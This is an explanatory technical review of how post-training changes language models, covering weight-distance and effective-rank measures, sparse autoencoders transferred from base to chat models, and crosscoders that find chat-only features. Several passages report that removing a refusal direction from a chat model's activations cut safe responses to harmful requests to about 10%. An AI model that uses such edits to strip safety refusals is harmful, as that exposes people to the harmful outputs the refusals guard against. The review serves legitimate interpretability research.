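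A small weight update can still have a distinctive effect. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied two failures, endless repetition and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes), by finding the small set of MLP activations associated with each. In their controlled training runs, SFT substantially shifted and rotated the region of activation space linked to the behaviour. Training on rewards mostly left that region in place but changed how often the model entered it or how strongly it affected the output. These results fit the difference in weight distances, though they cover only two behaviours.

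### An unchanged effective rank

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timber*, used rank to argue that post-training is superficial. They measured the effective rank of the weights, rather than of the update, in seven base and instruct pairs from Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, and found that it hardly changed. In layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the matrix that computes attention keys has an effective rank of 848 both before and after post-training. The effective rank averaged about 85% of the maximum. They inferred that post-training largely preserves the directions that the weight matrices use, and with them the knowledge from pretraining.

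This inference has a gap because effective rank depends only on the singular values. Replacing every output direction of a matrix with a random one while keeping the singular values would leave the effective rank unchanged, but the matrix would compute a very different function.

Altaf tested the argument with random updates. The original measurement held up, with post-training changing the effective rank by 0.13% in Qwen3-0.6B and 0.06% in Qwen3-8B. Altaf then added noise to the weights of the seven base models, scaled in each matrix to the length of the real update, and this also changed the effective rank by at most 0.5%. Changes should be small because no singular value of a matrix can move by more than the largest singular value of the update, so a short update barely changes the large singular values.

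The Qwen3-0.6B models then had to solve all 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems.

| Model | GSM8K accuracy | Change in effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 59.5% | none |
| Base with random noise, first draw | 4.1% | 0.50% |
| Base with random noise, second draw | 4.8% | not reported |
| Base with the real update's singular values in random directions | 5.8% | 0.48% |
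| Instruct (base with the real update) | 64.5% | 0.13% |
| Instruct with random noise | 11.9% | not reported |

An update of this length can therefore turn the base model into a working assistant or ruin it, and either way the effective rank of the weights barely changes. The third random update is the most informative because it matches the real one exactly on every rank measure and differs only in its directions. It did about as much damage as pure noise.

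Some of the low scores came from answers that ran into the length limit, but even among finished answers, the models with random updates got only 7–8% right, compared with 63% for the base model. A more serious limitation is that the test covers only one model and one task. Qwen3-0.6B's real update is also the largest of the seven, at 12.7% of the length of its weights, so noise the size of a smaller update would probably do less harm.

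The real update changed the effective rank 1.6 to 3.8 times less than noise of the same length, so post-training isn't arbitrary. Calling it superficial would be a much stronger claim. Altaf concludes only that this measurement cannot settle whether post-training is superficial or deep.

### Which part of the update matters

Qi and colleagues removed parts of real weight updates. They wrote each update in terms of the base matrix's singular directions, which splits it into three parts. The first changes the strength of existing pairs of input and output directions, the second connects existing input directions to different output directions, and the third adds directions that the base matrix does not use. To a first approximation, only the first part can change the singular values, and therefore the effective rank.

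They then rebuilt the models without the change in strength and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. In 24 of the 25 training steps that had improved the average score by at least a point, the rebuilt model stayed within 4.3 points of the full one. The exception was a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. It lost 20.3 points and often repeated itself, using the word "Wait" 172 times per answer instead of 46.

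This is only weak evidence that effective rank responds to the least important part of an update. In most of the 25 steps, the change in strength made up at most 1.1% of the energy, and removing a random piece of the same length also made little difference. Only two of the training sequences had a change in strength large enough for a fair test. In one, based on Qwen3-8B, removing it lowered the score by 4.3 points, while removing a random piece of equal length lowered it by 15.2. The other was the DeepSeek case, where the change in strength mattered a great deal.

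Behavioural tests address superficiality more directly than ranks do. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* measures the length, in bits, of the program needed to get strong performance from a model. Programs longer than about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) barely improved the post-trained versions of SmolLM3 and OLMo 3 any further, while the base versions needed much longer ones. On this evidence, post-training makes strong performance much easier to reach. But the post-training data included the training sets of both benchmarks, one for mathematics and one for instruction following, so some of the effect may be specific to them.

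### Scaling the update down

If the directions of an update matter more than its length, a model should tolerate a shorter update in the same directions. Wu and colleagues tested a selective version of this by keeping the strongest directions of the update, up to its effective rank, and shrinking the rest, often to a fifth of their strength. Average scores on five benchmarks rose by 0.4 to 1.7 points across seven models.

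Altaf could not reproduce the benefit on Qwen3-0.6B. The effective rank of an update is so close to that of noise that the cut-off keeps 83% of the directions and 98.9% of the energy, so the edit changes only the remaining 1.1% of the energy. Accuracy on GSM8K stayed at 62.3%. On GPQA-Diamond's science questions, where Wu and colleagues had reported a gain of about 5 points for this model, accuracy rose by 0.9 points, with an interval from −2.1 to +4.0. The two evaluations used different prompts and answer lengths, so a small real gain remains possible.

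Multiplying the whole update by about 0.75 worked better on GSM8K, raising accuracy from 62.3% to 65.8%. On GPQA-Diamond, the same edit lowered average accuracy by about 3 points, although the interval just included zero. Wu and colleagues had found uniform scaling fragile in Llama-3.2-1B. A factor of 0.95 raised the average slightly, from 27.60 to 27.85, but 0.90 lowered it below the original and 0.80 lowered it to 25.96.

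In *Improving INSTRUCT Models for Free*, İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested scaling much more broadly, on 18 models and 21 language tasks. Their method, partial adaptation, mixes the base and instruct weights as Wang did on the path from instruct to base. λ is the share of the update that stays, so λ = 0 gives the base model and λ = 1 the instruct model. They tested values from 0 to 1 in steps of one eighth. The tasks were few-shot, with several solved examples in each prompt. They also measured how often a judge model preferred each model's answers to open-ended questions over those of a GPT-4 model.

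| Model | Few-shot score, base | Few-shot score, instruct | Best few-shot score | λ at the best score | Change in win rate from instruct, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 59.4 | 58.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 | −15.81 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 55.7 | 55.4 | 57.9 | 0.5 | −9.95 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 57.1 | 58.9 | 59.5 | 0.75 | −1.57 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 69.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 | 0.625 | −0.93 |

The best few-shot score came at less than full strength in all 18 models, and in 17 of them it beat both the base and the instruct model. The gains are mostly small, and somewhat inflated because İrsoy and colleagues picked the best of nine settings on the same benchmark they report. Eight of those nine settings are below full strength, so the result for all 18 models is less impressive than it sounds. Better evidence is that in 15 models the best score beat both the base and the instruct model by more than half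 a point.

Shortening the update considerably often had little effect on the larger models' open-ended answers. Llama-2 70B kept at least 99% of its win rate with the update scaled to 62.5% of its full length (λ = 0.625), and its few-shot score was 5.9% higher than the full instruct model's. But Llama-3 8B lost almost 16 points of win rate at half strength, so the length of an update doesn't measure how much assistant behaviour it adds.

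### What weight measures can decide

Weight measures can show how far each stage of training moved a model, provided that rounding hasn't erased the change. They can also show whether one model descends from another. Altaf found that the SFT version of OLMo 2 1B appears to descend from a separately published checkpoint from a late phase of pretraining, not from the main release of the base model, as one would expect. The SFT model's weights have a cosine of 0.995 with that checkpoint's weights, but 0.00 with the main release's over all 112 matrices. The model's documentation doesn't explain the discrepancy, and Altaf has not confirmed the cause with the developers.

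Stable rank would not have exposed the use of the wrong base model. The difference between the two unrelated models has a stable rank of 0.077, almost the same as the real SFT update's 0.080 and far below the 0.336 of noise.

Plain cosine similarity needs every matrix to have a counterpart, so it fails if one model has had layers removed. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) compares models by their singular values instead. Three pairs of base and instruct models scored between 0.9997 and 1.0000, and a version of Mistral 7B with 6 of its 32 layers removed scored 0.92 against the original. No pair of unrelated models scored above 0.23.

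## Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model and applied to its chat version

Comparing weights shows how much they changed in post-training, but not which features of a text the model represents. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) split a model's activations into parts that people can often interpret. To compare a base model with its post-trained chat version, researchers can train an SAE on the base model and then run it on the chat model. If it works about as well on both, the two models' activations must have a lot in common.

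### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that learns to copy activation vectors while using only a few active parts at a time. Its input x is one activation vector, usually from the residual stream at one layer. An encoder turns x into a much longer list of numbers f, with one number for each latent, and a decoder turns f back into an approximation of x. In the notation of McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*,

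f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The matrices W and the vectors b are what the SAE learns, and σ is a function that sets most of the entries of f to zero. Each column of W_dec is the decoder vector of one latent, a direction in activation space. The reconstruction x̂ is therefore a sum of a few decoder vectors, each multiplied by the strength of its latent, plus a constant vector. Training lowers the loss

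loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

where ‖f‖₀ is the number of active latents and λ is the price of each one. Without the second term, the SAE could copy every activation with thousands of latents switched on, and no latent would need to mean anything. When only a few can be active, it pays to give a latent to something that recurs in the text, such as Python code. Researchers then label a latent by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

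SAEs differ mainly in their activation function σ. The Gemma Scope 2 SAEs set a latent to zero if it falls below a threshold learned for that latent. TopK SAEs keep the k largest latents and set the rest to zero. Older SAEs penalise the total strength of the latents rather than the number that are active.

In a toy example, activations have two numbers and the dictionary has three latents, with decoder vectors (1, 0) for code, (0, 1) for questions and (0.6, 0.8) for cooking. The encoder takes the inner product of the activation with each vector and keeps only the largest. For the activation (3, 4), the inner products are 3, 4 and 5, so only the cooking latent is active, and the reconstruction is 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which matches the activation exactly. For (3, 0.5), the inner products are 3, 0.5 and 2.2, so only the code latent is active, and the reconstruction is (3, 0), with a squared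 error of 0.25.

### The transfer test

To test whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) transfers, researchers train it on the base model's activations, then apply it to the chat model's activations without further training.

Explained variance compares the squared reconstruction error with the variance of the activations around their average. It is 100% for a perfect reconstruction, 0% for an SAE that does no better than always guessing the average activation, and negative for one that does worse. The number of active latents matters because an SAE can reconstruct activations more accurately by using more of them. Researchers also replace the activations with their reconstructions partway through a run, let the later layers finish, and measure how much the next-token loss rises.

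Studies often convert this last number into a percentage called loss recovered:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

"Loss with zeros" is the loss after setting the activations to zero, which ruins the model's predictions. In one of the tests below, on the chat version of Mistral 7B, the loss was 10.37 nats with zeros, 1.80 with the SAE's reconstruction and 1.70 with the original activations, so the SAE recovered (10.37 − 1.80) / (10.37 − 1.70), or about 99%. Nearly any sensible reconstruction scores well against such a poor baseline, so the added loss (0.10 nats here) is more informative.

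None of these numbers can be judged alone. The natural comparison is with an SAE trained on the chat model itself.

### The first tests, in 2024

In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on a middle layer of the base and chat versions of three models. They trained and tested the SAEs on the Pile, a large public collection of mostly web text.

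| Model | SAE trained on | SAE run on | Active latents | Added loss (nats) | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | base | base | 95 | 0.12 | 68% |
| | base | chat | 126 | 0.10 | 61% |
| | chat | chat | 101 | 0.08 | 69% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | base | base | 22 | 0.36 | 74% |
| | base | chat | 18 | 0.24 | 59% |
| | chat | chat | 27 | 0.43 | 76% |
| Gemma 2B (first version) | base | base | 39 | 0.45 | 78% |
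| | base | chat | 219 | 6.99 | −1,499% |
| | chat | chat | 60 | 0.06 | 79% |

On Mistral, the base SAE did nearly as well as the chat SAE, though it used more latents and explained less of the variance. Kissane and colleagues took the Mistral and Qwen results as suggestive evidence that base and chat models often have extremely similar residual streams.

In the Qwen rows, the base SAE explained much less of the chat model's variance than the chat SAE did, yet it added less loss. The choice of text may be the reason. Post-training had made Qwen worse at predicting web text, with a loss of 2.99 nats compared with 2.29 for the base model, so a reconstruction that drops some of what post-training added could improve its predictions there. The effect was clearer on the words of users' instructions, where replacing Qwen's activations with the base SAE's reconstruction lowered its loss by 0.51 nats.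 A chat model isn't trained to predict the user's words, so on such text an SAE may add little loss partly because it erases the effects of post-training.

The model's own answers are a fairer test. On Mistral's answers to about 50 instructions, the base SAE added 0.33 nats to the loss and the chat SAE added 0.30. Both did worse than on the Pile, which they were trained on.

The figures in the table leave out activations with extremely large norms, which make up at most 0.22% of the total in any model. Most of these come from the token that marks the start of every text, and in Mistral many come from line breaks. The base SAEs could not reconstruct them, and including them lowered explained variance from 61% to 32% on Mistral's chat model and from 59% to −160% on Qwen's. Training Mistral's base SAE on another 5 million tokens of chat-model activations raised it to 65%, close to the 69% of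 a chat SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens.

The main tests also used plain web text, so they left out the chat template tokens, which are among the most likely places for a chat model to differ from its base.

### The failure on the first Gemma

The base SAE for the first Gemma 2B model was useless on the chat version. Kissane and colleagues found that this model's weights had changed far more in post-training than those of other fine-tuned models. Wang later measured a relative distance of 0.610 for this model, which is consistent with their finding.

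In *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, Kutsyk and colleagues (2024) ran the test on specialised models instead of chat models. They applied existing SAEs for Mistral 7B to a version of Mistral fine-tuned on mathematics problems, and existing SAEs for the first Gemma 2B to a version of Gemma fine-tuned on Python code.

| Model | Activation cosine with base | Added loss, base | Added loss, fine-tuned | Explained variance, base | Explained variance, fine-tuned |
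|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 0.96 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 68% | 58% |
| Gemma 2B, Python | 0.67 | 0.51 | 4.21 | 97% | −1,027% |

Kutsyk and colleagues also compared how strongly individual latents activated on the same text in the base and fine-tuned models. Over a sample of up to 1,000 ordinary latents, the average correlation between the two models' activations was 0.96 for Mistral and 0.39 for Gemma. About a tenth of Gemma's latents had a correlation above 0.8, so a few latents may still work when the SAE as a whole fails. The researchers warned that this could be noise, and they did not read the passages that activated these latents.

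The Python model started from Gemma's instruct version rather than its base model, so the two studies found the same failure. A failure on one unusual model can't establish that weight distance predicts transfer. The explanation does fit Gemma 2 2B, the successor to that model, where base SAEs transfer to the chat version and the weight distance is only 0.049. It also fits Llama 3.2 3B, where they transfer at a distance of about 0.11. If weight distance determines transfer, the SAEs stop working somewhere between 0.11 and 0.61.

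### Later tests on chat text

*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) tested six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths in each. Its SAEs had 65,536 latents, with 100 active at a time, and were trained on 2 billion tokens of pretraining-style text. The paper ran them in three settings, which separated the effect of the text from the effect of the model.

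When SAEs trained on a base model were applied to that model, switching from pretraining-style text to real chatbot conversations raised the unexplained variance by about 5% (apparently percentage points). Switching from the base to the chat model on those conversations added another 2–3%, so the change of text raised it about twice as much as post-training did. SAEs trained on the chat models and on chat text did about 9% better than the transferred ones, despite training on only a quarter as many tokens.

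The Qwen2.5 models showed almost no drop in any setting. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data. If they are right, results on Qwen probably understate how much other developers' chat models differ from their base models.

Galichin and colleagues also doubted that transfer works only because the activations are alike. They ran both versions of each model on the same tokens and kept only the tokens where the two activations had a cosine below 0.9 (13–17% of tokens, depending on depth). On these tokens, they divided the base SAE's squared error on the chat activation by the squared distance between the chat and base activations. The ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the SAE's reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base activation was. Of the latents active in either model on a token, only 10–50% were active in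 both.

They call this feature drift, meaning that post-training changes when existing features are active and creates few new ones. The evidence fits that account but is weaker than it looks. A ratio of 0.3 to 0.7 leaves an error that is large compared with the gap between the models, and that error could contain new features. The overlap is also hard to judge without knowing the overlap on tokens where the two models agree, because a small change in the activation can change which of the weakest latents a TopK SAE keeps.

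Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, used SAEs trained on the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to study refusal in the instruct versions. As a check on Gemma, they continued training the base SAEs from five layers on chatbot conversations and compared these "chat SAEs" with the originals.

| Text | Normal loss | Added loss, base SAEs | Added loss, chat SAEs |
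|---|---|---|---|
| Pile, no chat template | 2.859 | 0.13 to 0.31 | 0.08 to 0.33 |
| Gemma's own answers | 0.299 | 0.13 to 0.18 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| Harmful requests, with chat template | 5.646 | −0.28 to −0.01 | −0.02 to 0.15 |

Yeo and colleagues considered the two kinds of SAE similar, and on the Pile they are. But on Gemma's own answers, the base SAEs added four to seven times as much loss as the chat SAEs, depending on the layer, even though both recovered at least 98% of the loss by the usual formula. The last row has negative numbers for the same reason as in Qwen, since it too measures how well a chat model predicts words that it never writes.

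### Rebuilding the refusal direction

Researchers can test an SAE by checking how well it reconstructs a known direction, such as the refusal direction, defined here as the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless requests. They pass the activations through the SAE, take the same difference between the reconstructions, and measure its cosine similarity with the original direction. Yeo and colleagues got 0.86 for the base SAE and 0.98 for the chat SAE. This means that about a quarter of the squared length of the base SAE's reconstructed direction (1 − 0.86² = 0.26) is perpendicular to the original, compared with 4% for the chat SAE.

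The chat SAE and the base SAE were trained on different text as well as different models, and the difference in text may matter more. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024) compares two SAEs for Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, trained with the same settings and number of tokens. One was trained on the Pile and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations. On chat text, the Pile SAE explained 75% of the variance and the LMSYS SAE explained 81%, a modest gap.

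The gap was much wider for the refusal direction. A single latent from the SAE trained on conversations approximated it better than 32 Pile SAE latents combined. This latent fired on the template tokens after a harmful request, just before a refusal. The closest match in the Pile SAE fired on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", and removing its direction from the model was less effective at stopping refusals. The researchers suggested that harmful text is fairly common on the web but harmful instructions are rare, so an SAE with about 32,000 latents does better to use them for other features.

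They also trained two SAEs on Qwen's base model. The one trained on conversations reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the SAE trained on the chat model's activations on the Pile. Much of the refusal direction is therefore already present in the base model's activations on chats. This doesn't mean the base model would refuse, since LMSYS-Chat-1M includes chatbots' replies and representing an upcoming refusal would help a base model predict them. The experiment also covers only one very small model, with one SAE per condition, and Qwen may have been pretrained on a lot of conversation.

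Galichin and colleagues tested how much of the refusal direction a few base latents could account for in Gemma 2 2B. They picked the 64 latents whose activity in the chat model differed most between harmful and harmless requests, then fitted the best combination of their decoder vectors to the refusal direction. The cosine similarity was only 0.51, compared with at most about 0.17 for 64 random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional activations. When they picked the latents by their activity in the base model instead, the cosine was 0.34, and only 5 latents were in both sets.

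Removing the imperfect copy from the chat model's activations cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as low as removing the true direction did. Adding it made the model refuse about half of a set of harmless requests. Removing the copy built from the base model's latents left about 70% of responses safe, and adding it almost never caused a refusal.

Galichin and colleagues conclude that post-training repurposes existing features for refusal. Their intervention shows that directions in a dictionary learned from the base model are enough to control refusal. The comparison between the two lists of active latents is less convincing. The researchers read the chat model's activations at the last token of its template, but the base model has no template, so they read its activations at a line break after the request. Some of the difference in active latents may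 come from this difference in tokens.

### What good average reconstruction can hide

Explained variance is an average over tokens, so a rare feature hardly affects it. Suppose post-training adds a feature that is present at one token in 1,000 and accounts for 20% of the variance there. An SAE that misses it completely loses 0.001 × 20%, or 0.02 percentage points, of explained variance. The gaps between base and chat SAEs in these studies are several points, so a loss this small would go unnoticed, even though the token could be where the model begins to refuse.

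An SAE can also reconstruct a new feature fairly well using a latent that represents something else. Suppose the chat model in the toy example learns to mark refusals with the activation (4, 3). The inner products with the code, question and cooking vectors are 4, 3 and 4.8, so the cooking latent is active and the reconstruction is (2.88, 3.84). The squared error is 1.96, so the SAE captures 92% of the activation's squared length of 25. Anyone reading the latents would mistake the refusal feature for cooking.

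Training a separate SAE on each model makes it possible to look for latents that only the chat SAE has, but these latents may be missing from the base SAE by chance. Two SAEs differ a lot even when they are trained on the same model. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that SAEs with 131,000 latents for one layer of Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their features when only their random starting weights differed.

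Google DeepMind's current open suite, Gemma Scope 2, avoids part of this problem. It has SAEs for every layer of the base and instruct versions of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The base SAEs train on text from the same distribution as Gemma 3's pretraining data. Each instruct SAE starts as a copy of the matching base SAE and trains further on the instruct model's activations, using prompts from OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M with answers generated by the Gemma models. McDougall and colleagues say this makes training faster and lets researchers compare the two SAEs directly, since each latent in one has a counterpart in the other. Starting from a copy also favours latents that keep their base-model meanings, because a feature that exists only in the chat model can get its own latent only if the further training repurposes an existing one.

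## Finding features that only the chat model has: crosscoders on Gemma 2 2B

Separate SAEs for the base and chat models differ partly by chance, and starting the chat SAE as a copy of the base SAE favours the base model's features. A crosscoder avoids both problems because it is a single dictionary trained on both models at once. It also separates latents that both models use from those that only one uses. The first counts of chat-only latents, which seemed to measure directly what post-training added, were much too high.

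### One dictionary for two models

Researchers run the base and chat models on the same text and record both activations, h_base and h_chat, at the same layer and token. The encoder combines the two vectors into one number per latent, the latent's strength f:

f_j = ReLU(e_j,base · h_base + e_j,chat · h_chat + b_j)

The vectors e and the number b are learned, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each latent then has two decoder vectors, one per model, which rebuild the two activations:

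rebuilt h_base = Σ f_j d_j,base + b_base

rebuilt h_chat = Σ f_j d_j,chat + b_chat

The strength f_j is the same in both sums. The models can differ only in the vectors that it multiplies.

The original version trains with an L1 penalty, which charges for the total strength of the active latents:

loss = ½‖error_base‖ + ½‖error_chat‖ + μ Σ f_j (‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,chat‖)

The errors are the actual activations minus the rebuilt ones, and μ sets the price of using latents.

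For example, a cooking latent might have decoder vectors (1, 0) for the base model and (1.2, 0) for the chat model, and a refusal latent might have (0, 0) and (0, 2). On a token where cooking has strength 3 and refusal has strength 2, the crosscoder reconstructs the base activation as (3, 0) and the chat activation as (3.6, 4). The penalty is μ × [3 × (1 + 1.2) + 2 × (0 + 2)] = 10.6μ.

Adding the two lengths separately encourages training to shrink one of them to zero. An ordinary SAE trained on the two concatenated activations would instead penalize the length of the concatenated decoder vector, √(‖d_base‖² + ‖d_chat‖²). If the chat vector has length 1, adding a base vector of length 0.1 increases the SAE's penalty by only about 0.005, but increases the crosscoder's by 0.1.

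### Sorting latents by the lengths of their decoder vectors

The relative norm difference compares the lengths of a latent's two decoder vectors:

relative norm difference = ½ × (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

The score is 1 when the base vector is zero, 0.5 when the lengths are equal, and 0 when the chat vector is zero. In the example, the refusal latent scores 1 and the cooking latent scores 0.58. Latents that score from 0.9 to 1 are usually labeled chat-only, those from 0.4 to 0.6 shared, and those from 0 to 0.1 base-only. The rest have no label. A chat-only latent can still have a base vector up to a fifth as long as its chat vector, since ½ × (1 + 0.8) = 0.9.

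Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder and this measure in 2024. When they compared a base model with its fine-tuned version, the latents appeared to fall into three clearly separated groups, and some had no direction in the base model. The working hypothesis was that these latents represented concepts introduced by fine-tuning.

Kissane and colleagues soon published an open replication on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Of their crosscoder's 16,384 latents, 14,652 were shared, 265 were chat-only and 98 were base-only. In 2025, a follow-up from the Anthropic group traced some of the apparently exclusive latents to the training objective. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), the follow-up did not estimate how many.

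Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) made that estimate in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. They trained two crosscoders on the same pair of models and the same layer, using web text and chatbot conversations. Each had 73,728 latents, 32 times the width of the activations, and they chose settings so that about 100 latents were active on an average token. One crosscoder used the L1 penalty and the other used a rule called BatchTopK.

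| Kind of latent | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |

The two crosscoders explained similar amounts of variance, about 84% for L1 and 88% for BatchTopK, but the L1 crosscoder found 24 times as many chat-only latents in the same two models.

### Complete Shrinkage

Minder and colleagues identified two ways the L1 loss can produce a chat-only latent for a concept that the base model also represents. In one, Complete Shrinkage, the loss forces the latent's base decoder vector to zero because the concept is weaker in the base model.

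Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 10 to the chat model's activation and one of length 3 to the base model's. Suppose also that the crosscoder's other errors have length 50 in each model and are at right angles to the concept. The Gemma crosscoder used a μ of about 0.04, which gives these losses:

| Decoder contribution for this concept | Half the error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
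| Base model, full length 3 | 25.00 | 0.12 | 25.12 |
| Base model, zero | 25.04 | 0.00 | 25.04 |
| Chat model, full length 10 | 25.00 | 0.40 | 25.40 |
| Chat model, shortened to 6 | 25.08 | 0.24 | 25.32 |
| Chat model, zero | 25.50 | 0.00 | 25.50 |

The solution with the lowest loss sets the base vector to zero and keeps a shortened chat vector. The latent's relative norm difference is then exactly 1, even though the base model represents the concept at 30% of its strength in the chat model. The missing part of the base activation ends up in the reconstruction error.

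### Latent Decoupling

In Latent Decoupling, the crosscoder rebuilds the concept in the base model, but with different latents. Suppose a concept has the same direction, with length 1, in both models. In some text, it is active in both models on 30 tokens, only in the chat model on 10, and only in the base model on another 10. Its strength is 1 whenever it is active.

The most readable dictionary would have three latents for this concept, one shared, one chat-only and one base-only. A dictionary with only the last two can reconstruct the activations just as well. Its chat-only latent is active whenever the chat model has the concept, and its base-only latent is active whenever the base model has it.

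| | Three latents | Two latents |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of the shared latent | 30 | none |
| Uses of the chat-only latent | 10 | 40 |
| Uses of the base-only latent | 10 | 40 |
| L1 penalty, before multiplying by μ | 30 × 2 + 10 + 10 = 80 | 40 + 40 = 80 |
| Total uses of latents | 50 | 80 |

The L1 loss is the same for both versions, so it does not favour the readable one. When the crosscoder uses two latents, one is classified as chat-only, although the base model represented the same concept on 30 of the 40 tokens where that latent was active.

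Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of such twins in the L1 crosscoder, each with a chat-only and a base-only latent whose decoder vectors had a cosine above 0.9. About 60% of these pairs were mostly active on different text, so the models seem to represent those concepts alike but use them in different contexts. Twins account for only about 3% of the 3,176 chat-only latents, but several base latents together can also rebuild a concept even when none of them is its twin.

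### Latent Scaling

To find the false chat-only latents, Minder and colleagues developed a test called Latent Scaling. It takes a latent's chat decoder vector d and strengths f_i over many tokens i, then asks what multiple β of them best fits some set of target vectors y_i. The best β minimises

Σ ‖β f_i d − y_i‖² = β² ‖d‖² Σ f_i² − 2β Σ f_i (d · y_i) + Σ ‖y_i‖²

Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives

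β = Σ f_i (d · y_i) / (‖d‖² Σ f_i²)

Suppose d has length 1 and the latent is active on four tokens, with strength 10 on each. If the chat activations extend 10 units along d on all four, β is 400/400 = 1. If the base activations extend 10, 2, 0 and 0 units along d, β is 120/400 = 0.3. When a concept is either absent or present at a fixed strength, β is the ratio of that strength to the latent's strength, multiplied by the fraction of the latent's active tokens on which the concept is present.

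A latent that exists only in the chat model should have a β near 0 on base activations, but it may not, because features have overlapping directions and d also picks up some other features. The test therefore uses the ratio of β on base activations to β on chat activations. A ratio near 0 suggests that the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 suggests that both models have it equally.

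Changing the targets separates the two faults:

- The error ratio uses what remains of each activation after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents. It is high when the base model has the concept but no latent rebuilds it, which is Complete Shrinkage.
- The reconstruction ratio uses the rebuilt activations. It is high when other latents have rebuilt the concept in the base model, which is Latent Decoupling.

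In the shrinkage example, the latent contributes a vector of length 6, and the remainders along its direction are 3 in the base model and 10 in the chat model. The β values are 3/6 = 0.5 and 10/6 = 1.67, so the error ratio is 0.5/1.67 = 0.3. In the decoupling example, the reconstructed base activations contain the concept on 30 of the chat-only latent's 40 tokens, so the reconstruction ratio is 0.75 and the error ratio is 0.

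Minder and colleagues call a chat-only latent chat-specific if its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5 and its error ratio is below 0.2. Neither example meets this definition. The cut-offs are a judgement call because the ratios vary continuously, but the ratios reflect how much the latent improves the reconstruction of each model.

### What happened to the 3,176 latents

Measured on 50 million tokens, the reconstruction ratios of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents overlapped heavily with those of its shared latents, and some error ratios reached about 0.5. Even a lenient test, which counts a chat-only latent as false only if its ratio is above 0.6, found that 2,132 of the 3,176 were false. Only 13 had reconstruction and error ratios both below 0.2.

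They repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models:

| Models compared | L1: exclusive latents | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive latents | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version of it | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
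| A Qwen 1.5B reasoning model and a version with more reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

"Exclusive" here means a relative norm difference of at least 0.9 in favour of the later model. In every pair, about half or more of the L1 crosscoder's exclusive latents were false. The share was highest in the last two rows, where both models were already post-trained and probably differed least. This is what one would expect if the loss produces a certain number of false latents however much the model really changed.

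The open replication by Kissane and colleagues had similar faults, so the problem isn't limited to one training run. Complete Shrinkage looked worse there, and 18% of the replication's chat-only latents had reconstruction ratios in the range typical of shared latents.

### Why BatchTopK avoids most false latents

BatchTopK replaces the penalty on strength with a fixed limit on the average number of active latents per token. For each token, every latent gets a score equal to its strength times the sum of its two decoder lengths. Across a batch of n tokens, the crosscoder keeps the strengths with the nk highest scores and sets the rest to zero. With k = 100 and 1,000 tokens, it keeps 100,000 strengths, so one token may have 150 active latents and another 50. After training, a fixed score threshold replaces this selection across the batch.

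This removes the cause of Complete Shrinkage, because the loss no longer penalizes a decoder vector in proportion to its length. In the example, keeping the base vector of length 3 lowers the error slightly without adding a penalty. The change also discourages Latent Decoupling, because the two-latent solution uses 80 places in the budget, while the three-latent one uses 50 and leaves the other 30 for other features.

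In the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma, the relative norm difference correlated well with the Latent Scaling ratios (0.73 for the reconstruction ratio and 0.87 for the error ratio). No chat-only latent had a reconstruction ratio in the range of the shared latents. The L1 crosscoder also contained real chat-specific latents, but the norm difference did not help find them. Interventions on the chat model support this: ranking by norm difference identified the latents that matter for chat behaviour in the BatchTopK crosscoder but not in the L1 crosscoder.

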